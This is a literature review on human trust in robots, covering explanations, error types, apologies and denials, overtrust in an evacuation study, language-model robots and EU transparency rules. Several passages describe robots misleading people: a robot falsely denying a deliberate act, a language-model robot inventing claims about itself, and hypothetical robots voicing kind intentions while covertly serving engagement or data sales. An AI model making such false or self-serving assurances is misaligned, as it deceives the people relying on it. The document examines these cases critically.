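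The effect of an explanation can also wear off. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, had people supervise a robot while doing a second task. Those who had received an explanation of its behaviour trusted it more at first than those who had not, but after several trials the two groups trusted it equally. People who have watched a robot for a while probably rely on what they have seen. The participants' survey answers did not show how their trust had changed, so experiments that rely on questionnaires may miss small effects of this kind.

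### Explanations that are too long or go unrequested

Most experiments give everyone the explanation and ask for their full attention, but a patient on a ward may be in pain, half asleep or talking to someone else. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) warns that explanations from language models can be wordy and can disrupt an interaction, especially in a group. A long explanation can also make it harder to notice the one fact that someone needs. If a robot is reversing towards a visitor, "Please step back" is more useful than an account of its route.

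If the robot waits for people to ask, its explanations can stay short and relevant, but people may not ask. Stange and Kopp report that participants in the living-room test hesitated to request explanations even though the researchers had told them to find out the robot's reasons. People who are nervous about talking to a robot may be the least likely to question it. Another research team has tried a button marked "Why did you do that?", which could make asking easier.

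### Reasons that people object to

A short, true and well-timed explanation can still reduce trust if the robot's reason is objectionable. Suppose the ward robot passes a patient who has been waiting for water and goes to a private patient who arrived later. If it explains that the hospital gives private patients priority, the waiting patient understands the robot better than before and has good reason to trust it less.

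*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) examined reactions to AI systems that harmed people and gave either outrageous or lawful but racially discriminatory reasons for their decisions. How harmful people considered a system had only a small effect on how much they blamed it, while their views about such systems in general had a larger effect. Participants who mentioned the developer or user when justifying their judgement blamed the system less and the user slightly more.

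The study looked at AI systems rather than robots, and it measured blame, not trust or threat. But the patient who didn't get her water may likewise blame the hospital instead of the robot. She can then complain to the people who set the priorities. She would have had no reason to do that if the robot had said only that it was busy.

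## Errors, surprises and the repair of trust

Suppose the ward robot tells a patient it will bring her water and then doesn't come back. A wheel may have jammed. The robot may have taken the water to another bed by mistake. Or it may have followed its instructions, which put private patients first. She is left without water in all three cases, but she should expect different things next time. A technician can fix the wheel. A robot that mixes up beds could also mix up tablets. A robot instructed to serve private patients first will keep making her wait until the hospital changes its instructions.

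People can trust a robot that works well without asking about intentions. After an error, their trust depends on what they think went wrong and whether they think anyone intended it.

### Mistakes and broken promises

Robots can fail at a task or break a social norm. Tian and colleagues, cited by Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, call these performance errors and social errors. A robot makes a performance error if it brings the wrong tablets, however politely, and a social error if it brings the right ones but talks over the doctor. Performance errors mainly give people reason to doubt a robot's ability, but social errors may also make them doubt its good will, which is part of moral trust.

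People weigh evidence about ability and honesty differently. A good mathematician can get a sum wrong and keep her reputation, but a student who cheats in one exam may never be trusted again. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, tested whether people also judge a robot more harshly for a deliberate wrong than for a mistake.

In the experiment, 82 people played a shooting game on tablets against the robot Nao. Now and then a player could either collect extra points or freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Nao promised not to freeze the participant's ship but then froze it. It told half the participants that it had hit the wrong button, and it cheered in front of the other half. After the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button. The researchers then recorded how many people froze Nao's ship at their first opportunity, even though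 the extra points were worth more on average.

| Robot's reaction to freezing the ship | What it did after the round | People who retaliated |
|---|---|---|
| Said it was a mistake | Apologised | 14% |
| Said it was a mistake | Denied it | 29% |
| Cheered | Apologised | 30% |
| Cheered | Denied it | 60% |

Nao did the same harm to everyone, so the difference in retaliation came from what it said about the harm. People who heard it cheer understood its apparent intention and were about twice as likely to retaliate. The groups no longer clearly differed at later opportunities to retaliate.

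Trust was highest when Nao apologised for a mistake, at 3.5 out of 7. It was 2.7 when Nao denied the mistake and 2.9 when it cheered and then apologised. Admitting a deliberate wrong also made Nao seem less honest. People who heard it cheer and then apologise agreed most strongly that it had lied to them (6.5 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for those who heard it cheer and then deny everything). Nao mentioned the broken promise in its apology, which may have reminded them of it.

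Sebo and colleagues also measured discomfort, which is closer to perceived threat than trust is. They report that an apology made Nao seem warmer than a denial did, but report no clear effect on discomfort. Losing 15 seconds of a game is annoying rather than frightening, so people may have wanted revenge on Nao without feeling threatened by it.

### Errors and deliberate choices

A robot can also harm someone through a choice that its designers consider reasonable. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, used a computer simulation of a military mission to compare such choices with errors. A virtual partner, either a human or a robot, led the way and warned the participant of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk.

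The explanation that attributed the partner's behavior to an error restored people's belief in its ability, benevolence and integrity, while the one that attributed it to a choice restored only their belief in its ability. So people could learn why the partner had led them into danger and still doubt that it cared about their welfare. The study measured trustworthiness rather than threat.

People judged the human and robot partners alike, and the reason for the harm mattered for both. Kox and colleagues had reason to expect a difference, because earlier experiments by Hidalgo and colleagues suggested that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results.

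It makes sense that moral trust recovers less after a choice than after an error, because a robot that puts speed before safety will presumably do so again, whereas one that missed a threat may detect the next. Kox and colleagues point out that such choices reflect the priorities of the people who programmed the robot. The patient who is still waiting for water could therefore forgive a delay caused by a mix-up more easily than one caused by a policy.

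### Refusals and changes of plan

Some behaviour looks like a failure only because people lack information. If a ward robot ignores a patient's call because it is taking urgent medicine to someone else, it has done nothing wrong, so apologising for an error would be misleading.

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, studied a refusal of this kind. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point would not come when they called. It told half of them "I'm busy" and the other half that it had to help someone leave the building first. In both versions the robot was helping someone the player could not see, and it became available again after 30 seconds.

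Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

| Robot's answer | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.1 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Gave its reason | 8.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

Hearing the robot's reason for refusing hardly reduced the initial drop in trust, but trust later returned almost to its earlier level in the group that heard it. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a refusal and think about the reason later. Players who heard the reason also rated the robot higher for integrity and teamwork after the game than before it, while the others rated it lower.

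The experiment has some weaknesses. "I'm busy" is curt as well as uninformative, so politeness may account for part of the difference. Giving a reason also helped much less on a longer trust questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game. Scores fell by 5.8 points out of 100 with the reason and 6.4 without it. The researchers did not measure how threatened players felt.

In *Explanations and trust* (2023), Lyons and colleagues tested a robot's explanations for a change of plan by showing 148 people videos of a search-and-rescue robot that first followed its planned path and later left it. After each search, the robot and its human partner discussed what had happened. Trust in the robot and ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity fell after the unexpected behaviour. People also held the robot more responsible and its partner less so.

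Lyons and colleagues compared four ways of handling the discussion after the robot changed its path. Trust held up best when the robot explained the change by describing what it had noticed around it. Such an explanation gives a reason and shows that the robot was paying attention. If the ward robot takes the long way round, "There was water on the floor" tells a patient more than "I changed my route." The study measured trust and responsibility but not unease, so a viewer could have accepted the reason and still found a robot that changes its own plans unnerving.

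### The expressive Pepper experiment

*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) investigated how people's brains and bodies respond when a robot behaves badly in conversation. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with the robot Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled. Half met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured and nodded, while the others met one that followed the same script but stayed still.

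In each of three rounds in Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, the participant chatted with Pepper and then made decisions with it. They picked the most useful item for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. They also ranked five paintings and could change their ranking after hearing Pepper's opinion. Pepper talked sensibly in the first two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked the participant to repeat things and defended its choices with illogical reasons.

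The researchers measured four things:

- A sensor on the forehead tracked oxygen in the blood at the front of the brain, which rises with brain activity.
- Saliva samples showed levels of oxytocin, a hormone that plays a part in social bonding.
- Questionnaires asked about trust and rapport.
- Video recordings showed how often participants changed a decision to match Pepper's advice.

Pepper's errors reduced people's trust in it and its influence on their decisions, whether or not it was expressive. Its influence fell by more than half. With the expressive robot, activity also rose in two brain regions, one that helps people notice uncertainty and broken expectations and another that helps them work out what someone else intends. Activity in the two regions became more closely linked, and men with a stronger link tended to have more oxytocin. Those with more oxytocin trusted the robot less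 and followed less of its advice. The researchers did not find this chain of associations with the motionless robot.

Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, conclude that oxytocin reflected suspicion rather than affection. They think that people treat a motionless robot's error as a technical fault and an expressive robot's error as bad behaviour. This would fit the idea that people look for intentions when a robot seems social. But neither suspicion nor perceived threat was among the four things they measured, and they inferred suspicion from the hormone. The evidence is also correlational and comes from exploratory analyses, so losing trust may have made the men more alert, rather than alertness making them lose trust.

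Accounts of the study differ on how much more trust the expressive robot lost. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in the expressive robot fell faster and further. Drexel University reports that trust fell sharply for both robots and that oxytocin rose with both. The best-supported conclusion is that errors damaged trust in both robots, and that the damage was more closely tied to people's bodily responses with the expressive one.

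The errors also combined rudeness with poor reasoning. People had good reason to ignore advice that made no sense, regardless of how they felt about the interruptions. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare a Pepper that interrupts but argues well with one that waits its turn but argues badly.

In the main sessions the errors always came last, when participants may have been tired. Further analyses that varied the order only weakly supported the oxytocin pattern. The study also included no women and only one model of robot.

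### Faulty behaviour with and without speech

Speech may protect a robot's reputation even if it doesn't mention the error. In *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots*, Krantz, Balkenius and Johansson (2022) ran two online experiments with videos of a humanoid robot called Epi. When someone held up an object, Epi either turned its head towards it or looked in a random direction. Participants rated their trust in Epi from 0 to 100 before and after watching.

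In the first experiment, with 110 people, Epi then recited facts about the object, and looking the wrong way did not clearly reduce trust. In the second, with 117 people, Epi stayed silent, and looking the wrong way reduced trust. Krantz and colleagues conclude that speech almost completely made up for the fault.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a clear effect and an unclear one may be almost the same size. Suppose the fault lowered trust by six points without speech and by four points with it, each with a margin of error of five points. Only the first drop would exceed its margin of error, but the two drops would differ by just two points, which could easily be due to chance.

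The two groups also differed in average age (27 and 39) and in what the researchers told them. The researchers told the first group that Epi would answer children's questions in a classroom and that the study compared voices, which may have drawn attention away from Epi's gaze. They told the second group that Epi was reporting objects to an operator. A single experiment could avoid these problems by randomly assigning everyone to one of four videos, with or without the fault and with or without speech. This would directly test whether the fault did less damage when Epi spoke.

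The content of Epi's speech also matters, because reciting facts about the right object showed that it had recognised the object despite looking elsewhere. Viewers may therefore not have considered the odd gaze much of a fault. The speaking robot also seemed more intelligent overall, but the fault lowered its intelligence ratings by about 0.2 points out of 5, compared with 0.3 for the silent robot. Speech seems to have raised ratings overall more than it reduced the effect of the fault. Krantz and colleagues measured trust and several impressions of the robot, but left out the perceived safety section of their questionnaire.

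### Apologies, denials, promises and explanations

After an error, a robot can try to repair trust. Esterwood and Robert (2022) divide most attempts into apologies, denials, promises and explanations. The examples below come from their later experiment in a virtual warehouse, except the explanation, which comes from *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025).

| Repair | What the robot says | How it could restore trust |
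|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time." | People forgive the error |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box that time" | People blame something else |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time" | People expect better behaviour in future |
| Explanation | "I mixed up the room numbers" | People understand the cause |

These categories overlap. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists an explanation and a promise among the possible parts of an apology. When Nao apologised for freezing a ship, it also promised that this would not happen again. Two experiments on "apologies" may therefore test different statements, which is one reason their results conflict.

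Denials have had especially mixed results. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which accepting blame worked better than denying it, and denial was sometimes worse than saying nothing. But Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which the most effective explanation blamed outside causes. People may accept such an explanation if it is believable, but resent it if they saw the robot make the mistake.

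Of the ways a robot can repair trust, a promise is the most closely tied to intentions, because the robot states what it means to do. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe one experiment in which a promise restored more trust than an explanation. In another experiment they describe, a robot promised to improve and then failed again, and the second failure reduced trust more than it would have if the robot had said nothing. A robot that promises to improve therefore needs a way to do so, such as new software or a clean camera lens.

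### Three errors in a row

Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, tested whether attempts to repair trust work better on people who attribute more of a mind to a robot. They recruited 400 people online for a task in which a robot picked ten boxes and the participant checked them. In four of the five groups, the robot chose the wrong box three times. After each error it apologised, denied the error, promised to improve or said nothing, depending on the group. In the fifth group, the robot made no errors.

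Before the task, participants rated the robot's capacity to have feelings and its capacity to plan and act on purpose. After an apology, each extra point of perceived feeling went with a change in trust that was 0.44 points more favourable. The difference was 0.32 points after a denial, 0.15 after silence and roughly zero after a promise.

Esterwood and Robert conclude that apologies and denials both work better when people think a robot can feel. The evidence is stronger for apologies, because the result for denials was not clearly different from the result for silence. Perhaps an apology seems sincere only if people think the robot can be sorry. Whether people thought the robot could plan made no clear difference to how well any repair worked, even promises, which they might have found more convincing from a robot that could act on its intentions.

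The researchers did not vary how much feeling the robot appeared to have, so people who saw more feeling in it may simply have been more forgiving. Esterwood and Robert also warn that making a robot seem to have feelings may be deceptive. In Müller and colleagues' studies, people who saw more of a mind in a robot tended to expect it to do more damage, so an apology that wins back trust by making a robot seem sorry might also make it more threatening. This experiment did not test that possibility because it measured only trust.

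According to the University of Michigan's *Robot* (2023), the same researchers ran another study in which 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes, and none of the four repairs fully restored its trustworthiness after the third. This may not be a failure of the repairs, because a robot that picks three wrong boxes out of ten is less reliable than it first seemed, and an apology that hid this would encourage people to rely on it too much.

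The University of Michigan's *Robots who goof* reports that the success of a trust repair can also depend on how human the robot looks. In a study described in an abstract listed by CPS-VO, people's attitudes affected how well repairs worked, particularly promises, and most of all after the second of three errors.

### Robots that admit their mistakes

A robot has to detect an error before it can apologise for it or explain it. Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve puzzles with a one-armed robot that sometimes froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. After an error, the robot sometimes carried on as if nothing had happened. At other times it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to fix it if necessary. In other cases it named the error, apologised and, if a piece was still out of place, corrected this itself.

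Trust averaged 6.7 out of 7 after a puzzle without errors and 5.7 after the first failure. When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the problem. A vague acknowledgement worked about as well as naming the error and fixing it. Acknowledgement made no clear difference when the robot froze, perhaps because the robot had already recovered on its own.

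A robot that keeps moving an empty gripper as if it were holding something looks unaware of what it is doing. Admitting that something is wrong shows that it can detect a problem, even if it can't identify the cause. But the robot also apologised whenever it acknowledged an error, so the apology may have helped as much as the apparent awareness.

Tabatabaei and colleagues also compared robots that repeated one kind of error with robots that made three different kinds. They expected people to adapt more easily to a familiar error. Their abstract reports a smaller loss of trust with repeated errors, but that difference could be due to chance. The robots differed clearly only in how intelligent they seemed after the second error. The study used only questions about performance trust and perceived intelligence, and the researchers chose errors that could not hurt anyone.

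In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that fetched bricks or counted them. After it failed, the robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This restored 44 per cent of the trust lost in the delivery task and 38 per cent in the counting task. Most of the recovery was in how people rated the robot's communication, while their belief in its competence recovered only partly. An apology gives people little new information about how well a robot does its task. The study measured trust but did not measure whether people found the robot threatening.

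### Errors that could hurt someone

Most of these errors made people lose a few points in a game or a few seconds. People may react differently to errors with serious consequences. *A matter of consequences* (2023) reports a study of 154 people who followed an interactive story about a robot, and another in which six people met a real robot repeatedly over three weeks. Errors damaged trust more when they came early and had severe consequences.

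Coming too close may be a particularly damaging error. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite research by Garcia and colleagues in which trust fell more steeply when a robot entered someone's personal space than when it stopped abruptly or turned a corner badly. The research again measured trust, but this sort of error is also the most likely to make people feel unsafe.

General unease about robots may also matter more after something goes wrong. In Webb and colleagues' firefighting game, people's negative attitudes towards robots were unrelated to their trust beforehand. Afterwards, those with more negative personal attitudes trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.38). This was the only clear result among eight correlations, so it could be due to chance. If it isn't, a nervous patient may get along with a ward robot until its first mistake, then find it harder than others to trust it again.

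Repairing trust after a collision might also require more than an apology. If the ward robot bumps into a patient's bed, apologising could persuade her that it was an accident, but she would still have a heavy machine beside her that had just failed to stop. The apology might also startle her, as the robot Cody's voice seems to have startled people when it broke a long silence. The robot should probably back away before it apologises.

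## When reassurance leads to too much trust

Feeling less threatened by a robot helps people only when the danger really is small. If a hospital robot bumps into a patient's bed, a good apology might calm her within minutes. But if the faulty sensor that caused the collision is still broken, she would be better off staying nervous and keeping out of the robot's way.

### Calibrated trust

Trust in a robot is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do, such as whether it can detect a drip stand, and what its software and operator will have it do with those abilities. A patient overtrusts the robot if she relies on it more than these facts justify. She trusts it too little if she flattens herself against the wall to avoid a robot that always stops in time.

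Suppose a robot passes patients in a narrow corridor 1,000 times a month. In 600 cases the patient hurries out of the way, and 1 in 200 of those who hurry falls. In the other 400 the patient stays put. The hospital then has the robot say, "I can see you, please stay where you are", and patients now stay put 900 times out of 1,000. The table shows the expected injuries per month for two robots, a safe one that hits 1 in 10,000 of the people who stay put and an unsafe one that hits 1 in 50.

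| Robot | Injuries without the reassurance | Injuries with the reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 11.0 | 18.5 |

With the safe robot, the reassurance prevents most of the falls and adds hardly any collisions, but with the unsafe robot it prevents 2.5 falls and adds 10 collisions. If falls and collisions are equally bad, the reassurance does more good than harm only when the robot hits fewer than 1 in 200 of the people who stay put. A survey of how safe patients felt could show the same improvement in both corridors.

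### The emergency evacuation experiment

The best-known evidence that people trust robots too much comes from a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot, secretly controlled by a researcher, guide people one at a time to a conference room. Half the participants saw it guide badly, for example by entering the wrong room and driving in circles. Each participant then read a magazine article in the room with the door closed while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot with its lights on, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different door, marked with exit signs.

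All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it perform badly. The researchers then tried other failures in smaller tests. In some, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In others, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave safely the way they had come in. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself.

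The main result is weaker evidence of overtrust than it sounds, because the robot was pointing to a real exit. The dark room is a clearer case, but few people faced it. At most 16 of the 42 volunteers were in the smaller tests combined. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists the researchers' other explanations for why people followed the robot. Participants may have known that they were in no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought that following it was part of the experiment.

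The robot had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. The researchers were concerned that participants seemed "willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" even after watching it make mistakes at a similar task. Participants may have taken a label that stated the robot's purpose as evidence that it was good at the job. In an NPR interview republished by BTPM (2016), Robinette similarly said that if a robot says it can do something, people will generally believe it.

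In the team's earlier studies in virtual environments, people did not follow a robot that had guided them badly. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, suggest that feeling in real danger may make overtrust more likely, perhaps because frightened people hand over responsibility. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes people in emergencies as tense, confused, pliable and likely to react to a robot without considering how well it performs. Wagner, who worked on the staged fire, argues that researchers can't assume laboratory results will hold in a real emergency. Participants in most of the experiments on clear intentions were calm, and many were watching videos, so those experiments may underestimate how readily frightened people would obey a robot.

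In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an emergency in which a robot's directions differed from the movement of a crowd of animated characters. People followed the robot more often when it explained itself. In a real emergency, this would save lives if the robot directed people to a better exit, but people could die if its directions were wrong.

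People who feel threatened by a robot may still rely on it. Robohub describes a senior thesis in which Serena Booth had a knee-high robot ask people to let it into a student residence, sometimes while delivering cookies. Follow-up interviews showed that people who had felt threatened were just as likely to help it enter, although Booth had expected those who thought it was dangerous to keep it out. Some may have wanted to get rid of it or avoid an awkward refusal.

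### Standing closer to a familiar robot

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, studied what happens as people get used to a robot's movements. They showed 25 people videos of HERB, a two-armed robot, reaching for a bottle in 13 places on a table. People could pick the robot's real movement out of three options 62 per cent of the time before watching the videos and 77 per cent afterwards. When the robot used its shoulder more and its wrist less, which looked less natural, accuracy rose only from 34 to 48 per cent, and showing people more examples did not help.

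The researchers then asked 16 people to stand as close to the real robot as they could while still feeling confident that its arm would not hit them. Each person watched the videos and then chose a spot again. On average they stood about 19 centimetres closer the second time, and eight of the 16 were now too close to be safe. Their comfort ratings hardly changed, from 6.52 to 6.56 out of 7, probably because they started near the top of the scale, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the increased risk.

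After the videos, the average spot people chose was very close to the true edge of the safe area. But if their guesses are scattered around that edge, roughly half of them will be too close. Standing ten centimetres too far away does almost no harm, whereas standing ten centimetres too close could mean being hit by the arm. People near a hazard therefore need to leave a margin for their own errors.

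The evidence has limits. The increase in the number of people standing too close fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers had also told people to get as close as they dared. No comparison group chose a spot twice without watching the videos, so people may have moved closer simply because the arm had not hit them the first time.

Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that making a robot's motion less predictable might sometimes be safer, because it would discourage people from coming too close. But it would also make the robot harder to avoid. A line on the floor showing how far the robot's arm can reach would keep people back without confusing them.

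### Robots that speak through language models

A robot with a large language model can reassure people fluently on almost any subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 86 studies of such robots and concluded that language models "often exacerbate overtrust". However, none of the five studies they cite for this has overtrust in its title. The titles are about topics such as how a robot coach should recover from an interruption and how a robot can ask questions in university classes. According to *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), nobody had yet measured whether these robots change people's decisions. Most of the relevant evidence comes from scripted robots and AI assistants without bodies.

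In *Sense and Sensibility* (2025), high-school students answered true-or-false questions and could change their answers after hearing a robot's. When they disagreed with the robot, they switched to its answer in 117 of 139 cases, including 34 in which the robot was wrong. Students with more experience using tools such as ChatGPT were more likely to follow the robot, even when it was wrong. This is a correlation, but habits people form with chatbots may carry over to robots, including robots that do not use a language model.

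Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, tested whether transparency prevents overtrust. They showed 176 people a video in which the robot Furhat told its user to take medication at 4 pm, although the user remembered 5 pm. In one version, the robot only stated the time. In the other, it explained that someone had changed the schedule on an iPad through the family's shared account.

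The explanation affected what people thought had happened. Half of those who did not hear it assumed the user had made a mistake, compared with 22 per cent of those who did. The share who thought someone else had altered the information was 5 per cent without the explanation and 35 per cent with it. But the explanation did not clearly affect what people said they would do. Among those who chose one of the two times, 61 of the 83 who had not heard the explanation followed the robot, compared with 52 of the 83 who had, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust ratings did not clearly differ either, and the researchers did not measure threat.

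The video left open which time was correct, so following the robot was not always a mistake. It is more worrying that some people would have followed it even though they suspected a problem. Of the 35 who blamed the robot, for example for a malfunction, 16 would still have taken the medication when it told them to, as would 12 of the 35 who thought someone else had changed its information. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues recommend better control over who can change a home robot's settings. This would protect people who understand the explanation but follow the robot anyway.

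People may also keep trusting bad advice because they never find out it was bad. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people were as easily persuaded by a language model that had been wrong four times in a row as by one that had been right. They came to rely less on the inaccurate model only when the researchers showed them the correct answers. Even then, it persuaded them 61 per cent of the time if they had been unsure of their own answer. If robots have the same effect, experience will correct people's trust in a robot's movements better than their trust in its speech, since a patient may never learn whether the ward robot was right about her tablets.

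Language models can also produce statements about the robot itself that nobody has checked. *See You Later, Alligator* (2025) describes a participant who asked a robot whether it was the one they had walked past near another building. The robot replied, "Yes, that's likely me". The paper advises researchers to tell participants afterwards that such answers may not be accurate. The ward robot could also assure a patient that it would never repeat what she told it, regardless of what the hospital did with its recordings.

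Children may be especially likely to believe such assurances. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) warns that a talking toy built on a language model can seem authoritative and emotionally safe to a child.

### False and incomplete statements of intent

A robot can state a kind intention that does not match what it does. A companion robot might tell its owner that it only wants her to be happy, while its software is designed to keep her talking for as long as possible. An operator can also hide one purpose behind another. The ward robot may truthfully say it is there to deliver medicines while also collecting information about patients for a marketing company.

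People do trust a robot less when they notice that it has misled them. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) tested a robot that handed things over either directly or with playful tricks, like those of Turkish ice cream sellers who pull the cone away as the customer reaches for it. The tricks made the handover more enjoyable and the robot seem more competent, but they reduced performance trust, moral trust and perceived safety. These participants could see that the robot was tricking them, whereas a patient who doesn't know about the marketing company has no reason to trust the robot less.

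Kind words are weak evidence of good intentions because any operator can have a robot say them. Suppose the operators of 10 in every 100 robots on the market secretly sell recordings, but all 100 robots promise that recordings won't be sold. A patient learns nothing from hearing the promise, since the chance that her robot's operator sells recordings is still 10 per cent. Now suppose that only robots that pass an inspection may make the promise. The inspectors catch eight of the ten robots whose operators sell recordings and pass all the others. That leaves 92 robots making the promise, and it is false for two of them. The patient's risk therefore falls to about 2 per cent, which gives her a good reason to believe the promise even though its wording hasn't changed.

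So honest disclosure can support calibrated trust if someone outside the company checks it. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* argues that claims of trustworthiness need evidence on three points: that physical risk stays within limits, that people can anticipate the robot's behaviour, and that their expectations match its abilities. For physical risk, it proposes a safety margin that testers can measure:

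margin = 1 − F / F_max

Here F is the force with which the robot touches someone, and F_max is the greatest force allowed for that person and setting. If the limit is 100 newtons, a contact of 60 newtons leaves a margin of 0.4, while one of 120 newtons exceeds the limit and gives a margin of −0.2. The robot also has to predict the margin before it acts. If it predicts that the margin will stay above 0.3 in 95 per cent of cases, testers can check the claim "I won't hurt you" by running many trials and seeing whether the margin falls below 0.3 in no more than 5 per cent of them.

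The purpose behind a robot is harder to test than the force it exerts. Inspectors can't observe a company's motives, but they can check what data leaves the robot, who pays for the service and what the software is set up to maximise. Their findings can go out of date when the company installs new software or sells the business.

### What the rules require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, it requires companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people are explicitly told whenever they interact with one directly. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain how to apply this duty. The law firm Stephenson Harwood lists humanoid robots and companion devices among the systems covered, and notes that the guidelines exclude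 simple rule-based automation. A ward robot that converses with patients through a language model would probably be covered, while a trolley that plays recorded phrases might not be.

The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction, as the law firm Covington explains. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, points out that the duty does not apply if it is already obvious that the person is dealing with AI. A manufacturer might claim this exception for a metal robot on wheels, but it would be harder to claim for a soft toy that chats with a four-year-old.

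Organisations that use AI for emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, which sorts people by bodily features, must also inform the people exposed to it. If the ward robot read patients' faces to judge their mood, the hospital would have to tell them so. Patients would then know more than that they were dealing with a machine, but they still might not learn why the hospital wanted the information.

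Article 50 therefore does much more to require disclosure than to help people understand the robot. It does not require a robot to make its next movement clear or to state whose interests it serves. A manufacturer could comply fully and still leave a patient unsure whether the robot would stop for her. The EU's data protection law does more to reveal the operator's purpose, since it generally requires organisations to tell people why they are collecting their personal data.

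The engineering standard IEEE 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems, requires more, but compliance is voluntary. It sets levels of transparency for several groups, including users, the general public, safety certifiers and accident investigators. At the middle level for users, a robot must be able to explain on request what it has just done. At a higher level, it must also be able to explain what it would do in a given situation. A patient could then ask whether the robot would stop if she stepped in front of it, but she would still need the certifiers to confirm that the answer was true.
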